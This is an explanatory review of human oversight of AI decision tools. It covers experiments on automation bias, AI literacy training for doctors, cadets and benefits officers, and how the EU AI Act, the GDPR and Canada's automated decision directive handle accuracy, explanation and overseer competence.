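*Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube and colleagues, came out of a 2025 seminar of specialists in computing, psychology, law and philosophy. It describes three increasingly demanding things that human oversight can achieve. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person relies on the system appropriately, and the two together can do better than either alone. A hospital's doctors may be able to take over when its software crashes even if they would make the software less accurate on an ordinary day, so the hospital should not cite their ability to take over as proof that they improve the software's accuracy.

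According to the framework, overseers can detect and correct an error only if they have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Building on Sterz and colleagues' conditions, the framework also requires that overseers be able and willing to act, and that a suitable action be feasible. These requirements help identify what went wrong in the experiments. Jabbour's clinicians had heat maps that showed what was wrong with the model but apparently did not notice or interpret the clue, so clearer heat maps might have helped. The participants who saw Bansal's adaptive explanations became more suspicious of doubtful outputs, but they needed better evidence about the reviews to find the right answer.

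Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, two people were formally responsible for oversight, and filling in the template revealed a risk that neither would take responsibility. No trial has yet compared error rates with and without the framework, so its value for catching mistakes is unproven.

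It also recommends oversight at more than one level. One person checks individual outputs as they appear, another looks for patterns across many cases and can have the system changed, and a third checks that the organisation is following the law. Some mistakes are visible only across many cases. If a fraud tool wrongly flags one in eight young claimants but one in twenty older ones, an officer who sees a dozen files a week is unlikely to notice, however good the explanations are, while an analyst with a year of results could find the difference in an afternoon.

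## How much training and technical knowledge does the user need?

An officer who sees a dozen files a week is unlikely to work out that the fraud tool performs badly for young claimants, but the department could tell the officer this in training. It could also send the officer on an AI literacy course on how machine learning works and tends to fail. Training on the fraud tool itself would cover its intended use, its known failures, what its scores mean and when to set them aside. Neither course would teach what the officer needs to know for the job itself, such as the benefit rules, what a genuine payslip looks like, or why forty people might share an address.

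A person can have any of these kinds of knowledge without the others. For example, a software engineer might understand the model perfectly but not recognise the address of the local hostel.

Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from a European think tank, matches the knowledge people need to their roles. Everyone in an organisation should know which AI systems it uses and what can go wrong with them. People who work with a tool should know its limits and how to check its outputs. Those who oversee a high-risk system should also be able to recognise malfunction, drift and bias, and know when to override the system. The benefits officer, who can stop a household's income, probably belongs in the last group.

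This proposal divides up what to teach sensibly, but it doesn't show that people who learn these things catch more mistakes. Interface reports that the existing validated tests of AI literacy are meant for students and the general public, and advises against issuing certificates until there are good tests for workers.

### Is a little knowledge of AI worse than none?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds. After most of their answers, they received advice that supposedly came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

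The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, based on two quiz questions, how much they had heard about AI, and their experience with programming and AI applications. People with the least background changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

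The study gives some reason to worry about short courses, but the evidence is limited. The middle group was the most easily influenced, but it did not necessarily make the most mistakes, because people who changed an answer could have been following good advice. Horowitz and Kahn also measured what participants already knew about AI and did not teach them anything about it. People who know a lot about AI may differ from others in many ways, and only 25 participants knew enough to answer both quiz questions correctly.

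*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a later study using the same task, did separate good advice from bad. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. The advice was right in about half of these rounds. When it was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

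All West Point cadets learn something about AI. Kahn and colleagues think this training and the cadets' military education may have helped, but say they cannot prove it. General knowledge of AI doesn't seem to be the explanation, because although the cadets had more of it, it did not predict who followed wrong advice in the adjusted analysis. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% correct in practice, compared with 52% for the public, and guessing would have scored about 50%. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap between the groups either. The cadets may also have been more motivated, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did.

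Cadets responded more than the public did to whether their adviser had been fully tested, which is relevant to the benefits officer. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they read that their adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% when they read that testing was still going on. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Someone who treats an untested tool like a tested one has missed an important warning that they could understand without knowing any computer science.

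Kahn and colleagues also report that the groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. But their analysis covers nearly every easier round with AI advice, so these figures seem to include rounds in which people had already given the right answer. The figures are therefore weak evidence about whether the cadets were too suspicious of good advice.

People can understand a warning and still not act on it. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) found that people followed wrong recommendations from a machine-learning system even when they could usually do the task alone, had information showing that the system's confidence was very low, and had the expertise to understand that information.

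### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate a model's answers critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult diagnoses from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the model's advice on three of the cases.

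Doctors who had access to the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with access to the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That is an average over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Using the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted it.

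The course did not fully protect doctors from bad advice. But every doctor in the trial had taken it, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. The trial also had no group working without AI, so some of the 14 points may come from doctors missing correct advice that would have helped them on three cases, rather than from being misled.

The next trial tested a change to what trained doctors saw on the screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating of its advice on each case. Three other language models supplied the ratings. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points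 higher than those who didn't, though the true gain could have been anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

A course can teach a doctor that the model sometimes makes mistakes, but a busy doctor also needs to know which of six answers to check first. The ratings probably helped for this reason, although the trial tested both cues together and can't separate their effects. The ratings may also work less well in practice, because other models can probably spot an error a researcher inserted more easily than one they would all make themselves.

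### Teaching people about one tool

Training on a particular tool can teach users where to expect mistakes. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people had a brief lesson on how a model's performance can vary between kinds of data. They then relied less excessively on the model for cases unlike its training data. Chiang and Yin later tested machine-learning literacy lessons for lay users and concluded, more cautiously, that tutorials in a suitable form can help some people rely on models more appropriately.

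Another approach is to teach people the patterns that a model uses. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), participants took tutorials based on a model that detects deceptive reviews. They found the tutorials useful but could not see why particular words were signs of deception. A benefits department could easily leave the same gap by teaching officers only that a shared address raises a claim's fraud score. If it also explains that organised fraudsters often send many claims from one address, officers can think of honest reasons for sharing one instead of just memorising a rule.

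He and colleagues tested whether people can judge their own ability. They gave 249 people six logic questions with advice from an AI that was right two-thirds of the time, and asked them to estimate their scores. Some participants then saw a tutorial that revealed the correct answers and explained any mistakes they had made. Everyone then answered six more questions.

People who had overestimated their first score were the least willing to take advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for people who had judged their scores accurately. Overconfident users may therefore ignore a tool that is right, rather than show automation bias. The tutorial did help people judge themselves more accurately, reducing the average error among those who had misjudged their scores from 1.67 questions to 1.14.

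The tutorial did not clearly improve participants' decisions. Those who had overestimated themselves did slightly better afterwards, though their gain in accuracy could easily have been chance. Those who had underestimated themselves got much worse, falling from 73% correct to 55%. He et al. suggest that the tutorial made these people think they were better than the AI.

At least part of the fall may be due to chance. People who underestimate their scores have often scored unusually well, partly by luck, and tend to be less lucky the next time. When He and colleagues compared everyone who had seen the tutorial with everyone who hadn't, they found no significant difference in accuracy. The experiment is better evidence that feedback corrects people's self-assessments than that it harms people who underestimate themselves.

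### Knowing the work itself

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the experiment with the clearest numbers on expertise, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

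| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the tool's suggestions were correct, beginners read mammograms almost as accurately as experts. A hospital that tested its staff only on those cases would conclude that experience hardly mattered. When the suggestions were wrong, experts were right more than twice as often as beginners, but they still misread most of the mammograms.

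The ten correct suggestions at the start show why users shouldn't rely on their first impressions of a tool. A tool that is wrong in 10% of cases has a 35% chance of getting the first ten right. An officer who finds real fraud in the first ten cases it flags could easily come to trust it too much.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study of breast imaging, also found that more radiological training strongly protected doctors against automation bias, with an odds ratio of 0.09. At that ratio, if half of the junior doctors had followed a piece of wrong advice, about 8% of the senior ones would have followed it. The study had 20 participants, who read descriptions of scans rather than the scans themselves, so the true effect could be much smaller.

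Expertise probably helps because it makes checking easier. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior and non-specialist users agree more often with wrong outputs, and that people defer more to a tool when its outputs are harder to verify. For example, an officer who knows the town recognises the hostel's address at once, while a new colleague has to look it up and may not bother at the end of a long day.

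If expertise protects people from a tool's mistakes, a tool that takes over their practice could gradually remove that protection. An experienced officer who mostly confirms flags may become worse at reading files, and a new officer who has always seen the flag first may never learn to read them well. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which Xin and colleagues followed 372 medical students through 12 months of work with AI tools. They used surveys to study how the students' use of AI related to their AI literacy and critical thinking, but surveys can't establish whether the students became worse at diagnosing patients by themselves.

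A department can test its officers for this more directly by occasionally giving them files without the tool's output and comparing the results with earlier ones. This would also give the officers some practice working without the tool. Repeating the test every six months would show how long the effects of training last, which the experiments above do not show because they didn't retest the same people months later.

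### A short course for the benefits officer

No experiment has tested a complete course for officials like the benefits officer, but the evidence suggests what it could contain and how to check whether it works.

The officer should first learn about base rates. A trainer in Department A could give the officer twelve flagged files and ask how many are likely to be fraudulent. The answer is about one, and an officer who expects that will look for the file that stands out. An officer who misreads the tool's 90% scores and expects eleven will look for confirmation in every file.

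The department could also show the answer on the screen, so the officer would need no arithmetic. *AI literacy requirements according to Art. 4 AI Act* (2025) distinguishes what individuals need to know from what their organisation needs to know. Here, the department's analysts can do the calculation, and the officer only needs to understand the result and know that it will change if fraud becomes more or less common.

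The officer also has to understand both types of error, because false flags reach officers every day but the frauds that the tool misses usually don't. An officer in Department A who sees eleven false flags for every real fraud may decide that the tool is useless, even though it catches most of the fraud. Officers may also make the opposite mistake and stop checking claims without flags. Researchers call it an error of omission when a user fails to act because the tool gave no alert. A trainer can test for this by putting an obviously forged payslip in an unflagged file.

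It is harder to teach users to recognise cases unlike those the tool learned from. Suppose a flood forces hundreds of families into three hotels. Their claims now show new addresses shared with many other claimants, so the tool flags them. Its accuracy on earlier claims doesn't show how often these flags are right. The trainer could give the officer two files with the same score, one ordinary and one from a flooded street, and ask which score deserves less weight. To answer, the officer needs to know roughly which years, places and claimants the tool's data cover. Chiang and Yin's experiment suggests that even a brief lesson on this can help.

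Officers need a separate lesson on what the score means. A score of 80 might mean that 80% of claims with that score are fraudulent, or only that this claim ranks above 80% of the others. It never means that the claimant lied. A good test is to ask the officer to write one sentence telling a claimant what the score established. "Our software selected your claim for checking" is correct, but "Our software found irregularities in your claim" is wrong because nobody has found any yet.

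Finally, the officer should learn about their own automation bias. A lecture is unlikely to be enough, as the doctors with 20 hours of training showed. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students had a lecture on AI's limitations and then did an exercise with a chatbot. The department could run a similar exercise on old files with known outcomes, including some that the tool flagged wrongly, and then show the officers which mistakes they missed.

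The results need careful scoring. Suppose the officer reviews 40 flagged files, of which 10 are honest claims:

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags rejected | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Correct flags rejected | 3 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 9 | 15 |

After the course, the officer catches more of the tool's mistakes but makes more wrong decisions. If a wrongful suspension is four times as bad as a missed fraud, the total harm still falls slightly, from 27 to 24. But the officer has become more suspicious of every flag and no better at telling good flags from bad. The department could have achieved the same effect by raising the tool's threshold.

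Ten wrong flags are also too few to judge one officer. An officer who catches half of wrong flags on average has a 17% chance of catching seven or more out of ten by luck. The department can draw firmer conclusions about the course by pooling all its officers' results, but it should give each officer more files before deciding whether they are ready.

### Can training make people care?

Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight include the overseer wanting to do the job properly, which none of these lessons address. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, tried to develop this attitude with an activity inspired by how early monastic communities made decisions. Participants read about an AI application, privately wrote down its risks or their recommendations, and chose the one they thought most important. They then sat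 in a circle and read their choices aloud, without comment, while the others took notes. In the longest version, small groups then agreed on a list of priorities.

The pilots involved 13 employees of an Italian company, 20 participants in a research workshop and 15 students. The employees discussed an assistant that their company was developing to answer questions from its internal documents. They rated the exercise 4.8 out of 5 for usefulness, and the company used a report of their recommendations in its later work on the assistant. One employee pointed out that different versions of the same document could lead the assistant to give conflicting or outdated answers, which is a specific failure that a user could learn to look for.

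The researchers at the workshop were more inclined to use stock phrases such as "human in the loop". Crafa and Scantamburlo suspect the subject felt more theoretical to them because the application was fictional. A benefits department should therefore base its training on its own tool and past mistakes. Officers might discuss what happened to a family whose payments the department wrongly stopped, and when somebody could have noticed the mistake.

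The pilots measured how people took part in the exercise and what they thought of it, but did not test whether it helped them catch errors. The exercise could make officers more willing to question a flag, though they would still need to know which ones to question.

### Commanders who decide in advance

A commander of autonomous systems may need much more technical knowledge than the benefits officer, because the commander may be unable to check each decision. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) discusses machines that act too fast for a person to follow, or too slowly for anyone to keep paying attention. A cyber defence may respond within a fraction of a second, while an underwater surveillance vehicle may go days without doing anything notable.

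Devitt proposes that commanders make the important decisions beforehand and record them in an "advance control directive". The model is the document in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. To write a directive responsibly, the commander has to understand what the system would do in situations that haven't happened yet. Devitt thinks this takes traditional military skills and five further abilities:

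- reasoning about complex hypothetical scenarios
- knowing how the system works, including its capabilities, its backups and the conditions under which it stops
- giving the machine instructions and interpreting its reports, including how confident it is
- understanding how the actions of people and machines lead to further actions
- reasoning with probabilities.

Commanders would practise in simulations that slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones until a person can follow each decision. Examiners would assess them in training and in reviews after real operations. Devitt suggests measuring their memory, decision-making and reasoning about probability, as well as skills for particular missions, but says suitable tests have yet to be established. Devitt leaves each country to decide how much training to require.

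Part of such a test could involve a drone that correctly classifies 95% of hostile vehicles and 95% of civilian ones, in an area where 5% of vehicles are hostile. Out of 2,000 vehicles, it will label 95 of the 100 hostile ones as hostile, but also 95 of the 1,900 civilian ones. If a commander lets it attack whatever it labels hostile because it is "95% accurate", half of its targets will be civilian.

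Other questions could not be answered by calculation. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should help civilians on a stranded ship if doing so would reveal its position. The vessel will either help or not, so a commander who hasn't thought about this beforehand has still made a choice.

Devitt admits that advance directives in medicine have often failed to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change in ways nobody planned for. War is at least as unpredictable. However well commanders understand the system, they also need to know when events have strayed too far from the plan for the directive to apply, and the system has to be able to stop at that point.

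### Who benefits from the training record?

Devitt, too, treats knowledge and ability as conditions of moral responsibility. Training can supply some of both, and without it a commander may sign a directive they don't understand. Devitt adds that a commander given only partial information, chosen to suit someone else's agenda, is not autonomous enough to be morally responsible for the result.

The argument that users need training to be responsible shows only that they need the knowledge. An officer who has worked near the hostel for years may not need to be taught about shared addresses. But the department has to teach officers what they couldn't otherwise find out, such as the tool's error rates and the limits of its data.

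Training can also work against the user. Devitt, drawing on Crawford, describes how militaries contrast "good apples", who do their duty, with "bad apples", who knowingly break the rules, and "mad apples", who have lost the ability to judge what they ought to do. Devitt suggests adding the "cooked apple", a sane, rational soldier whose role in a complex system has shrunk so much that they no longer understand or control what happens, but who takes the blame when something goes wrong. M. C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

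A course could put the benefits officer in the same position. After a wrongful suspension, the department can produce a signed form showing that the officer learned about bias, false flags and unusual cases. If the tool was wrong because of something that was neither in the file nor on the screen, the course could not have helped the officer prevent the mistake, but the form still makes them look more blameworthy. Interface similarly warns that early certification could become a box-ticking exercise.

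Training test results can help show when it is fair to blame an officer for missing an error. Suppose trained officers catch eight in ten wrong flags that involve shared addresses, such as hostels, but only one in ten of those that arise because the model overestimates the risk for young claimants. It is then reasonable to ask an officer to explain missing the first kind of error, but unfair to blame them for missing the second, because nearly every trained colleague would have missed it too.

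Officers might all score low because they are careless, even if they could have caught the mistakes. The department can check by giving some of them the same files and unlimited time. If they still miss the errors, they need better evidence or a better tool. If they catch nine out of ten with unlimited time but only one in ten on a normal working day, they already know enough, and the department should give them fewer files.

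## What do current rules require, and how do the requirements rise with the stakes?

The law partly determines how much an officer learns about a tool. In the EU, the AI Act covers tools in many fields, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that use personal data. Canada's federal government has a directive for its own departments. The American rules are narrower. *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling, covers risk scores in sentencing. The 21st Century Cures Act, also from 2016, covers software that advises doctors, and Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons.

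| Rules | Performance | Explanation | User competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | "Appropriate" accuracy, stated in the instructions | Deployers can interpret outputs; people affected can ask about the tool's role | Overseers need the necessary competence, training and authority |
| GDPR | No minimum for the tool | How the tool actually used the person's data | No set training, but a reviewer must have real influence |
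| Canada's directive (2023 text) | Tests for bias, then monitoring | General or individual, depending on impact | From no training to recurring courses |
| *Loomis* | No minimum | Written warnings; the formula stays secret | Judges must have independent reasons for the sentence |
| Cures Act | No minimum for software outside device rules | A basis that the doctor can review | Enough expertise to review it |
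| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Realistic testing | Controls and feedback that trained operators understand | Training in the system's abilities and limits |

None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy. They differ much more in what they require for explanation and training, and only Canada's has levels of requirements that rise with the stakes.

### When the European duties begin

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on developers and deployers of "high-risk" tools. An annex lists high-risk uses, including deciding whether to grant, reduce or withdraw essential public benefits. AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, also counts as high-risk.

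The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, these duties start on 2 August 2028. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance.

Tools already in use can have much longer to comply. If a benefits department in an EU country started using its fraud tool in spring 2026, the department and the developer have until 2 August 2030, unless somebody significantly changes the tool's design. That deadline applies only to tools intended for public authorities, so a private insurer could keep using an unchanged tool indefinitely without complying. The exemption also depends on when the first copy of a model went on the market, so an insurer that buys the same model in 2029 is exempt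 too.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks they mainly bought time. Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk AI and that the EU missed a chance to fix this. The benefits officer could object to the delay for the opposite reason, because it postpones the officer's right to proper training.

### An accuracy figure without a minimum

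*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk tools to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". The instructions must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. The Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could make tools easier to compare but would not settle how many errors are too many. *Recital 74*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, ties the appropriate level to the tool's intended purpose and the state of the art.

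The state of the art is a poor guide to how much harm a tool may do. Suppose the best fraud tool anyone can build still flags eleven honest claimants for every fraudulent one, like the tool in Department A. A department that bought it would still be wrong to suspend payments because of a flag.

The intended purpose is more helpful. The same tool may be accurate enough to choose which files an officer opens. If its instructions state that purpose, a department that uses its flags to stop payments is ignoring instructions that *Article 26* requires deployers to follow.

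*Article 13* requires the instructions to give the tool's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. But a developer could truthfully state "90% sensitivity, 90% specificity" for both departments in the earlier example, although a flag is correct 8% of the time in one and 69% in the other. The developer may not know how common fraud is in either department. Article 13 also requires, "where applicable", information that helps deployers interpret the output. A short table showing what a flag means at different rates of fraud would help a lot, but the article does not mention base rates.

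A truthful figure can also mislead, as Epic's figure for its sepsis model did because of how the company defined sepsis. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor a high-risk tool in use. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities. The article does not expressly require them to test the tool on their own cases before using it. A hospital could therefore comply without running a silent test and discover missed cases only after doctors had begun to rely on the alerts.

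The AI Act requires the instructions to state the tool's performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act gives no specific guidance on how much unequal treatment is unacceptable. A developer could report that the tool's flags are less often correct for young claimants but could not tell from the Act whether the difference is too large.

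The 2026 regulation does make such differences easier to find. Baum and colleagues pointed out that developers often lack the data to test for bias against particular groups. A new Article 4a lets deployers of high-risk tools use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough and they delete the sensitive data afterwards. Previously, the Act allowed only developers of these tools to do so. The European Union added that the wider permission creates no duty to look for bias.

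### What the officer and the claimant can find out

Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret a high-risk tool's output and use it appropriately, but not that they receive an explanation of each output. An officer who knows that a score of 80 ranks a claim above 80% of the others can interpret the score without knowing what raised it. The instructions must describe any features of the tool that help explain its output, but only "where applicable". The Act therefore does not prohibit opaque models.

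Article 86 gives the claimant the right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk tool, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the claimant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

How useful this is depends on what the officer did after seeing the flag. Suppose the officer compared the claimant's payslips with the declared income and found a difference of €400 a month. The department can explain that software selected the claim and that an officer suspended the payment because of the difference. The claimant can then dispute the €400 without knowing anything about the model. But if the officer suspended the payment because of the flag alone, the department would have to explain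 the flag, which may be impossible if the model is opaque.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The EU did not postpone it, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk tools, and the EU did postpone the rules that classify tools as high-risk. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article may have a limited effect because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right.

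From December 2027, deployers of listed tools that help make decisions about people must also tell those people that the tool is in use. This matters because a claimant who doesn't know about the tool has no reason to ask for an explanation.

### Two standards of competence

The Act has one rule about knowledge for everyone who works with AI and a stricter one for the people who oversee high-risk tools. The general rule, Article 4, has applied since February 2025. It originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, organisations have only had to take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, and they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The European Union explained that a stringent duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden on smaller ones.

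Article 4 still requires employers to consider what their staff already know, where they will use the tool and whom it will affect. A department that gave its benefits officers only a webinar on writing emails with a chatbot would have trouble showing that it had considered these things. But a department that offered a suitable course would not break the rule just because one officer learned nothing from it.

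For high-risk tools, Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. This rule concerns the people themselves, so offering a course is not enough if the overseer still lacks the competence. *Article 14* indicates what the competence is for. Developers must supply the tool in a form that enables overseers to:

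- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse an output, or decide not to use the tool at all
- stop it safely.

The Act does not specify how many hours of training an overseer needs or how well they must do in a test. It is also vague about "support". An officer who can recognise wrong flags but has four minutes for each file could argue that the department has not provided the necessary support, but the Act sets no minimum time per case.

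The stricter rule may not protect every user either, because it applies to whoever is assigned oversight. A department could assign oversight to an analyst who studies a year of results, and treat the officers as ordinary staff under Article 4. The officers would still make the individual decisions, perhaps without knowing how reliable a flag is.

Article 14 mentions automation bias and, as far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only this one, though overseers may also have others, such as a tendency to distrust algorithms. The Act's drafting history doesn't explain the choice.

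They find that the Act requires the developer to enable people to be aware of automation bias, although the bias arises in the deployer's organisation, for technical, psychological or social reasons. Suppose a developer puts "This score may be wrong" at the top of the screen, and the department then gives each officer 90 flagged files a day. The developer seems to have done its part, but officers will still accept wrong flags because they have no time to check them.

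The duty is also difficult to enforce. To prove that an overseer relied too much on a tool, a regulator often needs to know what the right decision would have been, which nobody knows for many decisions, such as rejecting a job applicant. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to the latest research on automation bias, and that both developers and deployers should be accountable for dealing with it. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of the bias instead of only requiring awareness of it. That idea has some support from the trial in which a model's errors seem to have misled doctors despite their 20-hour course.

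Article 14 adds a safeguard for one especially sensitive use, identifying people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The waiver can therefore apply where the safeguard may matter most, since a mistaken match in those fields could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

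### Canada's four levels

The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials to make them. Before using a tool, a department must complete an assessment and publish the result. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the answers produce a score, which places the tool in one of four levels. The directive's 2023 text set these requirements:

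| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely impact | Little or none; brief | Moderate; short-term | High; hard to reverse | Very high; irreversible |
| Training | None | Documentation only | Documentation and completed courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a check that staff completed them |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
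| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The explanation requirements also rose with the level. For a Level I tool, a department only had to publish a general explanation of common results. At the higher levels, it had to give a plain-language explanation to each person it denied a benefit or service.

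The largest change is between Levels II and III. A tool that delays a payment by a day might be at Level II, where decisions could be fully automated and staff could be given a manual without a course. A tool that leads to the suspension of a household's whole income would probably be at Level III or IV. The department would then have to train its staff, leave the final decision to a person and get top-level approval.

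This gives a department a reason to describe the harm as moderate, and the department completes the assessment itself. Publication helps because outsiders can dispute the result. Expert review also helps, though for Level II and III tools the department could meet that requirement with one contractor. Good safeguards can lower a tool's level, because a tool that earns at least 80% of the points available for them has 15% deducted from its impact score. But once the level is set, carrying out the measures the directive requires at that level does not lower it.

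The levels seem to be based on much the same features that matter to the benefits officer, especially the stakes and how easily someone can reverse the decision. However, they leave out performance. The 2023 text required departments to test data and models for unintended bias and to monitor outcomes, but it had no error limit that became stricter with each level. A Level IV tool could have had two expert reviews, regular training and ministers' approval without anyone deciding how often it may be wrong.

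The Level IV training check is also weaker than it may seem, because it shows only that people finished a course. An officer who finished it can still wrongly expect eleven of twelve flagged files from Department A to be fraudulent.

The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025. The government's *Progress on AI in government* lists the aims as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. A draft from seven months earlier, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), shows what officials were considering, but the adopted wording may differ.

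The draft would have closed several of these gaps. It added accuracy to the things departments must test but set no minimum. Departments would also have had to record each time an employee overrode a tool and use those records to find problems. Every level would have required training suited to the employee's role, with recurring technical training at Levels III and IV. But the draft's training table no longer mentioned a check that staff had completed the courses.

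It was also more precise about explanations. A person refused a benefit would have learned the main factors behind the tool's output, including their weights, and how officials had used that output. Knowing how officials had used it could be as useful to a claimant as knowing the factors, because it would show whether an officer had investigated the claim or simply accepted the flag.

### Reasons the tool really used

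Since 2018, the GDPR has given people rights over decisions that software makes by itself and that have legal or similarly significant effects. These include the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check.

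The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company running the check actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, telling the customer how different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

The word "actually" matters for methods such as LIME and SHAP. Suppose an approximate model gives income the most weight, so a bank tells an applicant that it refused them because of their low income, but the real model relied mainly on their postcode. The explanation is easy to understand but does not describe what the bank did with the applicant's data. Hadfield's proposal that a legitimate reason is enough, even if it did not produce the decision, seems hard to reconcile with the ruling. But the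 court did not say how closely an approximation must match the model.

Companies may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that they must then give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A similar arrangement could work for fraud tools, where an explanation might help people cheat. A judge could check whether the model treated the claimant fairly without publishing what triggers a flag.

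These rights depend on whether a person was really involved in the decision. If an officer approves whatever the software recommends, the department could avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by claiming that a human decided. The Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

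Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the test in British law is now whether there was "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, has long advised that reviewers must consider the case actively and need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. The ICO also lists contextual factors for choosing an explanation, but it doesn't set levels for them.

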